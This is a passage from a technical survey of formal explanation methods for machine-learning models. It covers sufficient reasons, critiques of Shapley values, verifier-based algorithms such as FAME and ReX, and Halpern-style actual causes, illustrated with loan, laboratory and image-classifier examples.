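Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, also consider contrastive explanations, which are the minimal sets of features whose change could flip the label. In the threshold model these are {x1} and {x2, x3}. They use the known result that every sufficient reason is a minimal set sharing at least one feature with every contrastive explanation. Either list can therefore be worked out from the other.

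### Finding a set by deletion

The standard algorithm starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one at a time. Each time, it asks whether some choice of the free features changes the label. If such a counterexample exists, the feature stays fixed. For the threshold model:

| Feature tested | Values still fixed | Counterexample | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 = 1, x3 = 1 | (0, 1, 1) | keep x1 |
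| x2 | x1 = 1, x3 = 1 | none | free x2 |
| x3 | x1 = 1 | (1, 0, 0) | keep x3 |

The result is {x1, x3}. One pass is enough, because freeing more features later cannot remove a counterexample that already exists.

If a model has three binary inputs, you can look for counterexamples by hand. For a neural network, the algorithm calls a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given range changes the label. For ensembles of decision trees, Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (*Beyond Explaining Predictions*, 2026) write each path through each tree as an if-then formula. They add the fixed values and the opposite of the prediction, then use a logic solver to check whether all these statements can be true together.

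The result depends on the order in which the algorithm tests features. If it had tested x3 before x2, it would have returned {x1, x2}. A reader who sees only one of the two sets may wrongly conclude that its second feature is necessary.

Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, avoid this by finding all the minimal sets for an image, using concepts instead of pixels. They erase concepts from a network's internal state and check whether it still predicts the same label. They assume that restoring a concept never moves the network away from its original label, so they can test a set with a single run in which all the other concepts are erased. For some photographs, "harbour" alone was sufficient for the label "ship", and "forest" for "deer", which suggests that the network relies on backgrounds. But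 the guarantee covers only the erasure of listed concepts, and anything not on the list stays in the internal state throughout the test.

### Minimal sets and minimum sets

A set from which nothing can be dropped is minimal, but it need not be the smallest. Suppose a door opens with a master key, or with keys A and B together, and the algorithm starts with all three. If it tests the master key first, it drops that key, because A and B still open the door, and then has to keep both. If it tests A first, it drops A and then B, leaving only the master key. Both results are minimal, but only the second is a minimum set, which has the fewest possible members. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an example of the same form.

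For n features, the deletion algorithm needs n calls to the verifier. Each call is already NP-hard for neural networks, which means that no known method is fast in every case. Finding a minimum set is harder still. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, show how the difficulty depends on the kind of sufficiency:

- If the other features take fixed baseline values, the problem is NP-complete. Finding the right set may be hard, but a single run of the network checks a proposed one.
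- If the guarantee must hold for every value in a range, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which computer scientists believe to be harder than NP. Here even checking a proposed set means ruling out every counterexample.
- If the prediction only has to survive with a given probability, the problem is at least as hard as a class called NP^PP, which researchers also believe to be harder than NP.

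For guarantees over a range, finding a set within a factor of about √n of the smallest size is as hard as finding the smallest set. With n = 10,000 pixels, that factor is about 100. These theorems concern the hardest networks, and Bassan, Eliav and Gur note that they do not directly predict how long approximate methods take in practice.

### An irrelevant feature with the highest score

Since 2023, Joao Marques-Silva, Xuanxiang Huang and others have used sufficient reasons to argue that Shapley values mislead. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. Marques-Silva and Huang give a small decision tree in which the only irrelevant feature gets the largest score.

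Their tree comes without an example, but it could describe a laboratory where nobody may work alone. A program sends a warning if the power is on and exactly one of three chemists is in. Suppose the power is on and nobody is in, so the program sends no warning. The three absences guarantee this result whether or not the power is on, which makes the power irrelevant. They form the only sufficient reason for the result.

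If all 16 combinations of the four inputs are equally common, the average output is 3/16. Revealing that the power is on raises the average by 3/16 if it is the first input revealed, by 1/4 if it is second or third, and by 0 if it is last. Its Shapley value is the mean of these four increases, about 0.17. Each absence has a Shapley value of about −0.12.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an even smaller example, with a model that returns a number. If x1 = 1, the output is 1. If x1 = 0, the output is −½ when x2 = 0 and 1½ when x2 = 1. At the input (1, 1), x1 alone guarantees the output. But learning x1 before x2 raises the average output by ¼, and learning it after x2 lowers the average by ¼. These changes cancel out, so x1 scores 0, while the irrelevant x2 scores ¼.

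To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 62% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. The problem is less frequent for a single explanation. Their counts imply that it affects 10% of all function-input pairs, and that an irrelevant feature has the highest score, as in the laboratory, in only 0.16%. Trained models are not a random sample of such functions, so these percentages are not error rates for real explanations.

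*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the misranking occurs for Boolean functions with any number of variables. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) extends the critique to models whose output cannot jump when the input changes slightly.

The signs of Shapley values could be used to defend them. In the laboratory, the power has a positive score because it makes a warning more likely, and the absences have negative scores because they prevent one. Marques-Silva and Huang reply that the power neither produces the present output nor changes it. They also found that in 12% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign.

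Another possible defence is that a different value function would give better scores. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* responds mainly by citing the large number of counterexamples. This is a weak response because they all use the same value function. But the laboratory example does support the critics. With a baseline of power off and all three chemists in, the power scores ¼ and each absence scores −1/12, so power, the irrelevant feature, still ranks first. Counting only the smallest sufficient reasons would not change the result either, because the laboratory has just one.

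A better reply is that "irrelevant" means only that a feature is in no sufficient reason. If one chemist walks in, the program sends a warning, but only because the power is on. Each chemist's absence is therefore a contrastive explanation by itself, but only while the power is on, and none of these explanations mentions the power. The logical account thus leaves out a context variable of its own. The power can be ignored when explaining why there was no warning, but not when asking what would happen if a colleague arrived. The critique refutes the idea that the highest-scored features guarantee the prediction, but it does not show that a feature outside every sufficient reason is unimportant to the model's behaviour.

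Létoffé and colleagues propose keeping the Shapley formula but replacing the value function with one based on sufficiency. In the simplest version, a set is worth 1 if it guarantees the label and 0 otherwise. Each absence then scores 1/3 and the power scores 0. But in the threshold model the scores are still 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, because the sets that guarantee the output are the same sets that produced a 1 from the all-zero baseline. This change removes irrelevant features from the ranking, but a reader still cannot recover the two pairs from the scores.

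### Which inputs the guarantee covers

A guarantee over every combination of features also covers combinations that never occur, which can make the sets needlessly large. Suppose the household's program forecasts high gas use only if there are four coats and many scarves in the hall. On real days the two always go together, so either one is enough to guarantee the forecast. But the deletion algorithm also checks the case of four coats and few scarves, so it has to keep both features. If the program required ten items that always appear together, the set would contain all ten, even though one would be enough.

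Most verifiers for neural networks instead limit how far each free input may move from its present value. This makes proofs feasible but changes what the set explains. Suppose a network recognises a handwritten 7, and no pixel may change by more than 5% of the brightness range. If no such change can alter the label, the empty set is sufficient, although it doesn't identify what makes the picture a 7. If the set is not empty, holding its pixels fixed ensures that small changes to the others can't alter the label. Another 7 with the same values in those pixels could still get a different label.

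### Training a network to output its own set

Bassan, Eliav and Gur avoid the search by training the network to produce a set along with its prediction. The network has a second output with a number between 0 and 1 for each feature, and the features above 0.5 form the set. During training, the input goes through the network twice, the second time with new values for all the features outside the set. The training minimises

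prediction error + λ × change in the prediction on the second pass + ξ × size of the set

where λ and ξ are weights. The new values can come from a baseline, from random sampling, or from a search for the small changes most likely to alter the label.

With this last option, the sets for handwritten digits contained 1.4% of the pixels and passed the sufficiency test on 99.3% of test images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they contained 0.5% of the pixels and passed on 81%. Anchors passed on 89% of ImageNet images, but its sets contained 20% of the pixels and took about two minutes per image to compute, while the trained network takes a small fraction of a second. The training also changes the network being explained. Its accuracy fell by 4.7% on ImageNet and rose slightly on digits.

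These sets do not guarantee the prediction, since they failed in 19% of cases on ImageNet. The results also depend heavily on what replaces the other features. For ordinary digit networks, the sets from Anchors passed in 98% of cases when the other pixels changed slightly, 91% when they took random values, and only 16% when they all became zero.

On film reviews, the sets covered 29% of the words when a placeholder replaced the others and 50% when random words did. Bassan, Eliav and Gur explain that the prediction is harder to preserve with random words, because they can push the review towards the opposite verdict. The 50% figure may partly reflect the method itself, because set size also settles near 50% when ξ is close to zero.

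### Freeing many pixels at once

FAME keeps the guarantee and speeds up the deletion. Testing all the features separately and freeing every one that passes is unsound. In the threshold model, x2 and x3 each pass alone, but freeing both can change the output.

Boumazouza and colleagues solve this by adding up worst cases. For each rival label, the method computes how far its score is below the predicted label's and an upper bound on how much each pixel could narrow that gap. Suppose the gap is 10 points, and three pixels could narrow it by at most 4, 3 and 2 points. The total is at most 9, so the method can free all three at once, but not a fourth pixel that might add 2. It then recalculates the bounds with those pixels free and looks for more to free. Finally, it tests the remaining pixels individually, and an exact verifier can shrink the set of fixed pixels further.

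The table compares the full procedure with VERIX+, the leading earlier method, on two networks for handwritten digits and two for traffic signs.

| Network | Size, VERIX+ | Size, FAME | Seconds, VERIX+ | Seconds, FAME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 | 224 | 13.9 | 13.7 |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 | 114 | 56.7 | 33.8 |
| Signs, fully connected | 313 | 333 | 56.2 | 9.3 |
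| Signs, convolutional | 338 | 322 | 185.0 | 138.1 |

FAME was faster on all four networks and found smaller sets for three of them. All four are tiny by current standards, and the first has only 20 hidden neurons. The guarantees cover changes of at most 0.05 per pixel for digits and 0.01 for signs. Even so, the set for the first network contains 224 of the image's 784 pixels, which is too many for a person to understand as a reason for the prediction.

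Boumazouza and colleagues also tried a deeper network that recognises objects in small colour photographs. The exact method ran out of time or memory. FAME finished, but its search took about 32 minutes per image, and the sets it found contained between half and three quarters of the pixels, depending on the configuration. Some of those pixels are probably unnecessary, because the bounds overestimate how much a pixel can affect the prediction.

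### Models built so that minimum sets are easy to find

A minimum set is much easier to find if the features do not interact. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, study models that add up one small network per feature:

f(x) = b + f1(x1) + … + fn(xn)

Suppose such a model puts a loan applicant 5 points above the cut-off. Within the permitted range, changes to her income could lower her score by at most 4 points, changes to her debts by 3, to the age of her account by 2 and to her number of cards by 1. If only income is fixed, the other features could together lower her score by 6 points, which would reverse the approval. If income and debts are both fixed, the other two could lower it by at most 3, so the approval is guaranteed. Fixing any other single feature would allow a larger drop than fixing income, so a guarantee requires at least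 two features.

The method uses a verifier to bound each feature's largest possible loss, only as precisely as it needs to rank the features. It then finds the cut-off point in the ranking by repeated halving. On a breast cancer dataset, its sets had 4.0 features on average and took 36 seconds to find, compared with 16.6 features and 635 seconds for the deletion algorithm in its default order. But on credit data, deletion in a well-chosen order also produced sets of 3.8 features, the same as the new method. On home loan data, the new method was slower than default deletion, taking 318 seconds rather than 146, though its sets were about a third of the size.

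People usually read additive models by plotting each feature's curve from sample points. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues tested this kind of sampling by replacing every proof with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. The sets became smaller and took a few seconds to compute, but only 31% of them on the credit data and 25% on the home loan data were sufficient, because the samples missed narrow dips in the curves.

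### What happens when interactions return

Additive models are easy to explain because they exclude interactions between features, but many prediction tasks need those interactions. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) add terms that depend on several features. They prove that finding a minimum set of features that guarantees a prediction is then as hard as for unrestricted networks, even if each term contains at most a fixed number of features.

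They offer two ways around this. One is to require a stricter kind of sufficiency that treats every term separately. Suppose an output is the sum of two terms that share x2, with all other features fixed. If x2 = 0, the terms are −2 and 3, and if x2 = 1, they are 3 and −2. The sum is 1 either way, so x2 can be left out of the set. But the stricter test uses the lowest value of each term, gets a worst case of −2 − 2 = −4, and keeps x2 in the set. No input can produce that worst case, because x2 would have to be 0 in the first term and 1 in the second. The sets this test returns are therefore always sufficient, but they can be larger than necessary.

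The other way is to allow features to interact only within small, separate groups. The method then treats each group as one unit and finds true minimum sets.

Refaeli and colleagues tested both on nine datasets, with interactions between pairs of features and changes of up to 0.1. The grouped models gave smaller sets than deletion on all nine datasets and were faster on seven. On the home loan data, their sets contained 21% of the features, compared with 55% and 62% for two versions of deletion. The stricter test was faster than deletion on eight datasets but gave the smallest sets on only four. Larger interactions remain difficult. On bicycle rentals, using groups of up to four features instead of pairs raised accuracy from 91.6% to 93.0% but made it much harder for the method to finish.

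### A guaranteed label with no guaranteed confidence

A sufficient reason guarantees the model's label but not its confidence in that label. Chagas and colleagues measure the lowest confidence the model can have in its label while the features in the set keep their values. For one person in an income dataset, a model was 98% confident. Fixing five features was enough to guarantee the label, but changing the other nine could lower the confidence to 51%.

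Their remedy changes one step of the deletion algorithm. The solver computes the worst possible score, and the algorithm frees a feature only if that score stays beyond a chosen threshold. For the same person, a set of six features guaranteed 89%.

In most of Chagas and colleagues' tests, there was a large gap between the model's confidence and the confidence that ordinary sufficient reasons guaranteed. For one of the two classes in a spam dataset with 57 features, the model's average confidence was 92%, while ordinary sufficient reasons used 13 features and guaranteed 52%. When they required the sets to guarantee three quarters of the model's original score, measured before conversion to a probability, the guaranteed confidence rose to 89% and the sets grew to 19 features.

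A stronger guarantee does not always need a larger set. In 1% to 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and the class, another set of the same size had a higher guaranteed confidence. Chagas and colleagues therefore compute a new set from scratch instead of adding features to the old one. The guaranteed confidence is still a worst case over every combination of values for the free features, including combinations that no real person has, so it may be far too pessimistic for the people who match the set.

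## Explanations built on causal models and actual causes

A sufficient reason must hold for every combination of the other features, even combinations that never occur, because its definition does not account for how features affect one another. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl instead started from a causal model of a situation and asked which actual events caused the outcome. Halpern later revised their definitions, and Chockler and Halpern (2024) apply the current version to machine-learning models in *Explaining Image Classifiers*.

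### Actual causes

In a structural causal model, an exogenous setting fixes the outside factors, and the equations determine everything else. The values X = x are an actual cause of an outcome in that setting if they meet three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- **AC2.** For some other values x′, and some (possibly empty) set W of other variables with actual values w, the outcome would not have occurred under do(X = x′, W = w).
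- **AC3.** No smaller part of X meets AC2.

If W is empty, AC2 is the everyday but-for test, which X passes if the outcome would not have occurred without it. A nonempty W handles cases where that test gives the wrong answer. In a well-known example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so the but-for test does not count her throw as a cause. But Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle does not break, so her throw is an actual cause. Billy's throw is not an actual cause, because Suzy's rock breaks the bottle whether or not he throws.

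An actual cause can also consist of several values. If one match is enough to burn down a forest and two people each drop one, neither match alone is an actual cause, but the two together are.

### Sufficient causes and the three arsonists

If a fire needs two matches, each match is an actual cause, although neither would have burned the forest by itself. A sufficient cause has to meet a stronger set of conditions:

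- **SC1.** X = x and the outcome both occurred.
- **SC2.** At least one of the values in X = x belongs to an actual cause of the outcome, possibly together with values outside X.
- **SC3.** Under do(X = x), the outcome occurs in every exogenous setting.
- **SC4.** No smaller part of X meets SC1 to SC3.

Chockler and Halpern illustrate these clauses with the example of a dry forest and three arsonists. They use the first three settings in this table, and the fourth is added here because SC4 requires it.

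| Setting | Matches needed to burn the forest | Arsonists who drop a match |
|---|---|---|
| u1 | one | 1 and 2 |
| u2 | one | 1, 2 and 3 |
| u3 | two | 1 and 3 |
| u4 | two | none |

Arsonists 1 and 2 both dropping matches is a sufficient cause of the fire in u1 and u2. In u1, their two matches together are an actual cause. In u2, the actual cause is all three matches, but the pair still meets SC2, which lets us add the third match to form that cause. The pair also meets SC3, because forcing arsonists 1 and 2 to drop matches burns the forest in all four settings. It is not a sufficient cause in u3, because arsonist 2 did not drop a match there.

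The pair is minimal only because of u4, where a single match would go out. In the other three settings, the forest burns if we force only arsonist 1 to drop a match, so his match alone would meet SC3.

### What the listener thinks possible

Halpern defines an explanation relative to a set K of exogenous settings. The values X = x explain the outcome relative to K if they meet these conditions:

- **EX1.** In every setting in K where X = x and the outcome both hold, some value in X = x belongs to an actual cause of the outcome. In every setting in K, do(X = x) produces the outcome.
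- **EX2.** No smaller part of X meets EX1.
- **EX3.** X = x and the outcome occur together in at least one setting in K.

K contains the settings the listener considers possible. A listener who considers all four settings possible needs to hear about two arsonists, because two matches might have been necessary. Someone who knows that one match is enough considers only u1 and u2 possible, so "arsonist 1 dropped a match" is a full explanation for that person. Someone who knows that two matches are needed considers only u3 and u4 possible, and needs to hear about arsonists 1 and 3.

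The number of matches needed is a context variable because it affects the outcome and none of these explanations mentions it. K records what the listener already knows about it. A feature attribution has a baseline that specifies a comparison, but it has no component like K to specify which facts the reader can take for granted.

In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2005) treat an explanation as a fact that the listener is not yet sure of and that would, if true, be an actual cause of the outcome. They borrow the example of Mr Johansson, who has lung cancer after years of work in asbestos manufacturing. To explain his cancer, a speaker should mention whichever fact the listener doesn't already know, his job or the link between asbestos and cancer. Since that link is part of the causal model, an explanation can include part of the model itself.

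EX1 is strict, but Chockler and Halpern also define partial explanations, which assign a probability to each of its two parts. β is the probability that do(X = x) produces the outcome. α is the probability that X = x includes part of an actual cause, among settings where X = x and the outcome both hold.

With probabilities, the choice of K matters even more. Suppose a classifier labels a brain scan "no tumour". Very few people have brain tumours, so in a sample of the general population almost any value of a single pixel goes with that label, and β is high. Changing that pixel and some others to match a scan with a tumour would flip the label, so α is high too. But one pixel is a poor reason to believe that a brain is healthy. Chockler and Halpern instead use scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and require α and β to be very close to 1. The explanation must then include pixels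 from all the likely tumour sites.

### When sufficiency brings necessity with it

Mothilal and Tan measured the sufficiency and necessity of top-ranked features using definitions from Halpern's theory, but they changed the necessity clause. They require an ideal explanation to contain a complete actual cause in every setting, whereas Halpern allows values outside the explanation to complete the cause.

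Chockler and Halpern illustrate this change with an election in which a candidate needs only one vote. Three people, A, B and C, can each vote for the candidate or abstain, and all three vote. Under Halpern's definition, each person's vote is an explanation of the victory. Under the altered definition, no single vote is an explanation, because the candidate would have won without it. The only explanation is that all three voted.

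The same thing happens with images. A cat's ears and nose may be enough for the label "cat", and so may its tail and hind paws. Under the altered definition, neither set is an explanation by itself, and all of these parts are needed together. Most people would accept either set as an explanation, so the correction is right, though the altered definition does show how much would have to change to reverse the result.

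For many models, nobody needs to check the necessity clause at all. Chockler and Halpern prove that SC2 follows from the other three clauses under these conditions:

- no input affects another;
- the outside factors can produce every combination of inputs;
- the inputs include every direct cause of the output;
- at least one combination of inputs gives a different output.

The proof starts with a smallest set of changes to the inputs that reverses the outcome. When no input affects another, the original values of the changed inputs form an actual cause. At least one of these values must be in X, because if X kept its values, SC3 would guarantee the original outcome. X therefore contains part of an actual cause.

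The proof fails if inputs affect one another. Suppose a shop opens if the manager or her assistant is there, and the assistant comes exactly when the manager does. Both are there, so the shop is open. The assistant's presence guarantees an open shop, so it meets SC1, SC3 and SC4, but it is not part of any actual cause. The manager would still open the shop without the assistant. But if the manager stayed home, the assistant would too, and the shop would be closed, so the manager's presence is an actual cause by itself.

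In *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, Kelly and Chockler (2025) prove that if no input affects another and K contains every combination of inputs, Halpern's explanations are exactly the sufficient reasons, and his actual causes are exactly the contrastive explanations. His definitions therefore differ from the logical ones only if the inputs affect one another or the listener can rule out some of the settings.

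### Three kinds of sufficiency in one loan application

Dependence between inputs matters most to people who want to act on an explanation. In *Causal Explanations and XAI*, Beckers (2022) imagines a bank that grants a loan if

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

where savings = 0.3 × income + deposit. Customers with savings of more than 1,000,000 also rent a safety deposit box.

Everyone with a safe-deposit box gets a loan, so a model trained on the bank's records could predict approval from the box alone. Advising an applicant to rent a box would be absurd, because renting one does not add to anyone's savings.

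An applicant with an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 has savings of 15,000 + 25,000 = 40,000. Her total is 50,000 + 200,000 = 250,000, so she qualifies. If the bank tells her that her income and deposit are sufficient, she might conclude that she does not need so much in savings and spend 20,000. Her total would then drop to 50,000 + 100,000 = 150,000, and the bank would refuse the loan.

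Beckers separates three meanings of "sufficient" that this conversation confuses:

- Values are weakly sufficient if setting them produces the outcome in every exogenous setting, as long as nobody interferes with the other variables. The applicant's income and deposit are weakly sufficient.
- Values are directly sufficient if they produce the outcome even when someone forces all the other variables to arbitrary values. Savings of 45,001 are directly sufficient, because five times that amount already exceeds 225,000.
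- Values are strongly sufficient along a set N if they determine everything in N, including the outcome, whatever anyone does to the variables outside N. The applicant's income and deposit are strongly sufficient along a set that contains her savings and the loan decision.

Beckers proposes that an explanation should always state N, the set of variables that must be left alone, as well as the values. The bank would then have told the applicant that her income and deposit are enough if she leaves her savings alone. The explanation has to mention savings, a context variable, but she does not need to know its value. Leaving savings alone is different from holding them fixed at 40,000, which would itself be an intervention.

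The three meanings coincide if no input affects another. In that case, there are no variables between the cited values and the output to intervene on. If the other inputs are left alone, exogenous factors determine their values, and across all settings of those factors this covers the same combinations as setting the inputs arbitrarily. Numbers typed into a program do not affect one another, so someone who only wants to know why the program produced an output can ignore the distinction. It matters to the applicant because spending her savings changes a number that the bank will later enter.

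The same difference affects advice after a refusal. An applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in savings, so his total is 200,000. If his savings stayed the same, he would need an income of just over 100,000. But his savings grow with his income, so just over 85,000 would be enough, again provided that he doesn't spend the extra savings. A standard counterfactual explanation, which changes one input and leaves the rest unchanged, would give him the higher figure.

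Beckers also gives his own definition of an actual cause, which always includes a contrast. Suppose a third applicant has an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000. She would get the loan even with no income, because the deposit alone contributes 250,000 to the total. Yet her income of 250,000, as opposed to 200,000, is an actual cause of the approval, because at 250,000 she qualifies whatever happens to her savings, while at 200,000 she would still need some of them. This is useful to know if she plans to change jobs and spend the savings.

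### Searching an image for sufficient pixels

For image classifiers, the assumption that inputs do not affect one another is easier to defend. Chockler and other colleagues built a tool called ReX on this assumption. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* that covering part of a photograph leaves the remaining pixels unchanged. If a person steps in front of a bus, the visible part of the bus looks the same. Although pixels are strongly correlated, changing one does not change another. They note that the assumption may fail for models that first predict named concepts and then use them to choose a label.

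ReX gives each pixel a switch, which shows either the original pixel or a fixed masking colour. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that preserves the label when all the others are masked. Since an image has too many subsets to try, the tool approximates:

1. It divides the image at random into four regions and runs the classifier on the combinations of visible regions.
2. It gives each region a responsibility of 1 divided by the number of regions in the smallest minimal combination that includes it and preserves the label. If the label needs both quarters of the left half, each gets ½.
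3. It divides the responsible regions again, keeping any partner region visible, and stops when a region has fewer than ten pixels.
4. It repeats the process from other random divisions and averages the results for each pixel.
5. It adds pixels to a masked image, starting with the most responsible, until the original label returns.

The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels instead of exponentially. The resulting set of pixels is certain to preserve the label for that masking colour, because the last step tests it on the classifier, but it may include a few unnecessary pixels. In the experiments, the sets averaged 3% to 5% of the image.

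Responsibility is also a kind of attribution, and on its own it is no more informative than a Shapley value. In the threshold model, with zero as the masking value, each input belongs to a sufficient pair, so all three have a responsibility of ½, and the scores do not show that x1 is indispensable. ReX avoids this weakness by using responsibility scores only to decide which pixels to test first.

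One test image shows a bus with a person standing in front of its middle. ReX found a small set of pixels around the rear tyre that was sufficient for the network to classify the image as "bus". Another sufficient set consisted mainly of the front tyre but also needed a small piece of the rear one. Someone who saw only the first set would not learn that the network could also have recognised the bus from a different set of pixels.

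### The right label with a confidence of 0.04

A set of pixels can preserve a model's label while losing nearly all of the model's confidence in it. Kelly and Chockler give the example of a photograph that a network labels "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. ReX found a very small sufficient set of pixels, but the network's confidence given that set was only 0.04. "Washbasin" still ranked first because the network's confidence is divided among a thousand labels.

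They therefore distinguish several kinds of set. A sufficient set preserves the label when the rest of the image is masked. A set is necessary if masking only that set changes the label. A complete explanation is both sufficient and necessary, and a user can also require a minimum confidence. The strictest version also requires the set to reproduce the original confidence, but "complete" here is unrelated to the completeness axiom.

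For the washbasin, the network's confidence was 0.757 on the complete explanation, higher than on the whole photograph. With those pixels masked, the network labelled the rest "toilet seat". Kelly and Chockler had to add pixels until the set covered 82% of the image to bring the confidence back down to 0.6. The added pixels lowered the confidence, even though the network also labelled them "washbasin" on their own. A small explanation of the label can therefore leave out most of the pixels that determined the confidence.

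A set of pixels that is sufficient against one masking colour can also stop being sufficient when more pixels are revealed. For a photograph of a ladybird, a small set of pixels was enough for the right label. Revealing 10 or 20 more changed the label to "eft", a young newt, although the network classified the whole photograph correctly. Kelly and Chockler define a stronger form of sufficiency, in which the label must stay the same whichever of the other pixels are masked. Their algorithm only approximates this. At each step it tests two images, one with the selected pixels visible and one with them masked, so it can miss a combination like the one that produced the label "eft".

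They ran the algorithm on three networks and three sets of photographs, including about 4,000 from ImageNet. On the fastest networks it took around six seconds per image. They also ran it with pixel rankings from LIME and from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients in a network's last layers to highlight regions. The average sufficient set covered about 4% of the image with ReX's ranking and 14% with LIME's. With Grad-CAM's, it covered about 5% on one network and 61% on another. With all three rankings, reproducing the original confidence required more than half of the image. The pixels at the top of an attribution map can therefore be enough to produce a label, but an engineer has to run the model to find out how many are needed.

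### Finding every cause when inputs depend on one another

Unlike pixels, the features in most tabular data depend on one another. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) presents an algorithm that finds all the actual causes of a network's prediction when a causal model connects the inputs. The inputs are binary, and the causal model's equations are logical formulas.

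Their running example is a network that scores loan applicants and labels anyone with a score of 0.5 or more as high risk. One applicant has a high income, high expenses, a negative cashflow, no unsecured debt and no guarantor, and scores 0.66. To test whether a feature is a cause, the algorithm changes that feature. For each other feature, it tries both letting the feature follow its equation and holding it at its actual value as part of the set W in AC2. With four other features, there are 16 combinations.

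The algorithm tests many combinations at once. It leaves the choices open, computes an interval of possible values for each feature, and passes these intervals through the network to get bounds on the score. If the lower bound is at least 0.5, no combination can change the label, and the algorithm discards them all. If the upper bound is below 0.5, it has found a cause. Otherwise, it settles one open choice and repeats the calculation for each option.

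For the missing guarantor, the first bounds are 0.35 and 0.83, which are inconclusive. The algorithm then splits the problem according to whether unsecured debt follows its equation or stays at "no". Both resulting intervals are above 0.5, so two further calculations rule out all 16 combinations. High expenses are a cause, because without them the score falls to 0.41. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but only if unsecured debt stays at "no". In this applicant's exogenous setting, removing the negative cashflow would otherwise produce unsecured debt.

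The algorithm tests small sets first and skips any set that contains a cause it has already found, which enforces AC3. Each of n features can be part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to its equation, so in the worst case there are about 3ⁿ combinations to check, or 2.3 × 10¹³ for 28 features. In Strobel and colleagues' tests on random causal models, every run with up to 28 features finished within three minutes, and the median time at 28 features was 34.5 seconds. Checking every combination failed at 22 or more features. The new algorithm timed out in a third of runs at 30 features and in all runs at 34.

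Ignoring the causal model changes which causes we find. For a second applicant, a high income would be enough to lower the risk label, because it would also change her expenses and cashflow. If we treat the features as independent, no single change is enough, and income is a cause only together with expenses or unsecured debt. In the random models, treating the inputs as independent recovered only a third of the true minimal causes. Three quarters of the sets it produced changed the prediction but were larger than necessary, and 5% did not change it once the other features followed their equations.

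The error rate was higher in a case study of SNAP, an American food-assistance programme. Strobel and colleagues trained a network to flag households whose benefits might contain errors. Ten of its 20 inputs follow from the other ten under federal regulations. For example, "has an elderly or disabled member" follows from two separate entries. The network flagged 11 distinct profiles, and the median number of causes per profile was 23 when the method took the regulations into account and 50 when it did not. Without the regulations, the method reported 1,118 causes in total, but 167 of them (14.9%) no longer changed the prediction when the researchers recalculated the dependent entries. The researchers call these causes spurious.

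That word is too strong by Halpern's definition. AC2 allows one to hold any other features at their actual values, and holding all of them there gives the network the same inputs that changed its prediction in the independent version. Each of the 167 sets therefore passes AC2 and must contain an actual cause, although the set itself may be too large. The sets fail the everyday test, in which the dependent entries follow the rules. The definition also has a weakness, since it allows combinations that no household could have, such as a disabled member in a household with no "elderly or disabled" member.

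The causes explain the network's predictions, not the errors in people's benefits. The network was right for 62.8% of households in the test data, while always predicting the more common outcome would have been right for 60.3%. Strobel and colleagues also stress that the 14.9% figure applies only to this causal model and network and should not be used as a general estimate.

### A credit score that nobody checked

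Holding a variable at a value that contradicts its own equation produces impossible households in the SNAP study, but it gives the right answer in other cases. In *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026) describe a bank that checks only men's credit. It lends to men who pass and refuses everyone else. Alice has bad credit, but the bank refuses her without checking it.

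Under the everyday test, neither Alice's gender nor her credit is a cause on its own. If she had had good credit, the bank would still have refused her because she is a woman. If she had been a man, the bank would have refused her for failing the credit check. AC2 allows us to hold fixed the fact that she did not fail a check. If we then change only her gender, she gets the loan, so her gender is an actual cause. Her credit is not, because changing it would not get her the loan whichever variables we held fixed.

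Pearl's probability of necessity has no such step. In a second version of the example, the bank checks the credit of 20% of women and 90% of men and refuses everyone it does not check. It accepts 90% of women who pass the check and 5% of men who fail it. With good credit, Alice would have had a 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 chance of a loan. As a man with bad credit, she would have had a 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 chance. The probability of necessity is therefore four times as high for her credit as for her gender, even though the bank never checked her credit.

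Part of this error comes from leaving out a known fact. If the calculation includes the fact that the bank did not check Alice, her credit gets a probability of zero, because better credit would not have led to a check. But her gender still gets at most 0.05, because changing it activates the credit check, a path that was blocked in reality, and the check produces the same refusal. Including more facts about Alice cannot solve this, because the intervention on gender also changes the variable for whether the bank checked her. A second intervention has to hold that variable fixed.

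Beckers gives a hiring example with the same structure. One interviewer rejects every religious applicant and the other rejects every non-religious one, so no applicant's result depends on religion. A fairness test based on simple counterfactuals would pass this process. Beckers proposes testing for actual causes instead, and by that standard religion caused every rejection.

Urbaniak and colleagues compute a graded score by repeatedly drawing random sets of variables to change and random sets to hold at their actual values, then averaging how much the changes matter. Halpern's definition requires only that at least one suitable set exist. Urbaniak and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a variable's score is positive exactly when it is an actual cause. They score gender above credit in Alice's case.

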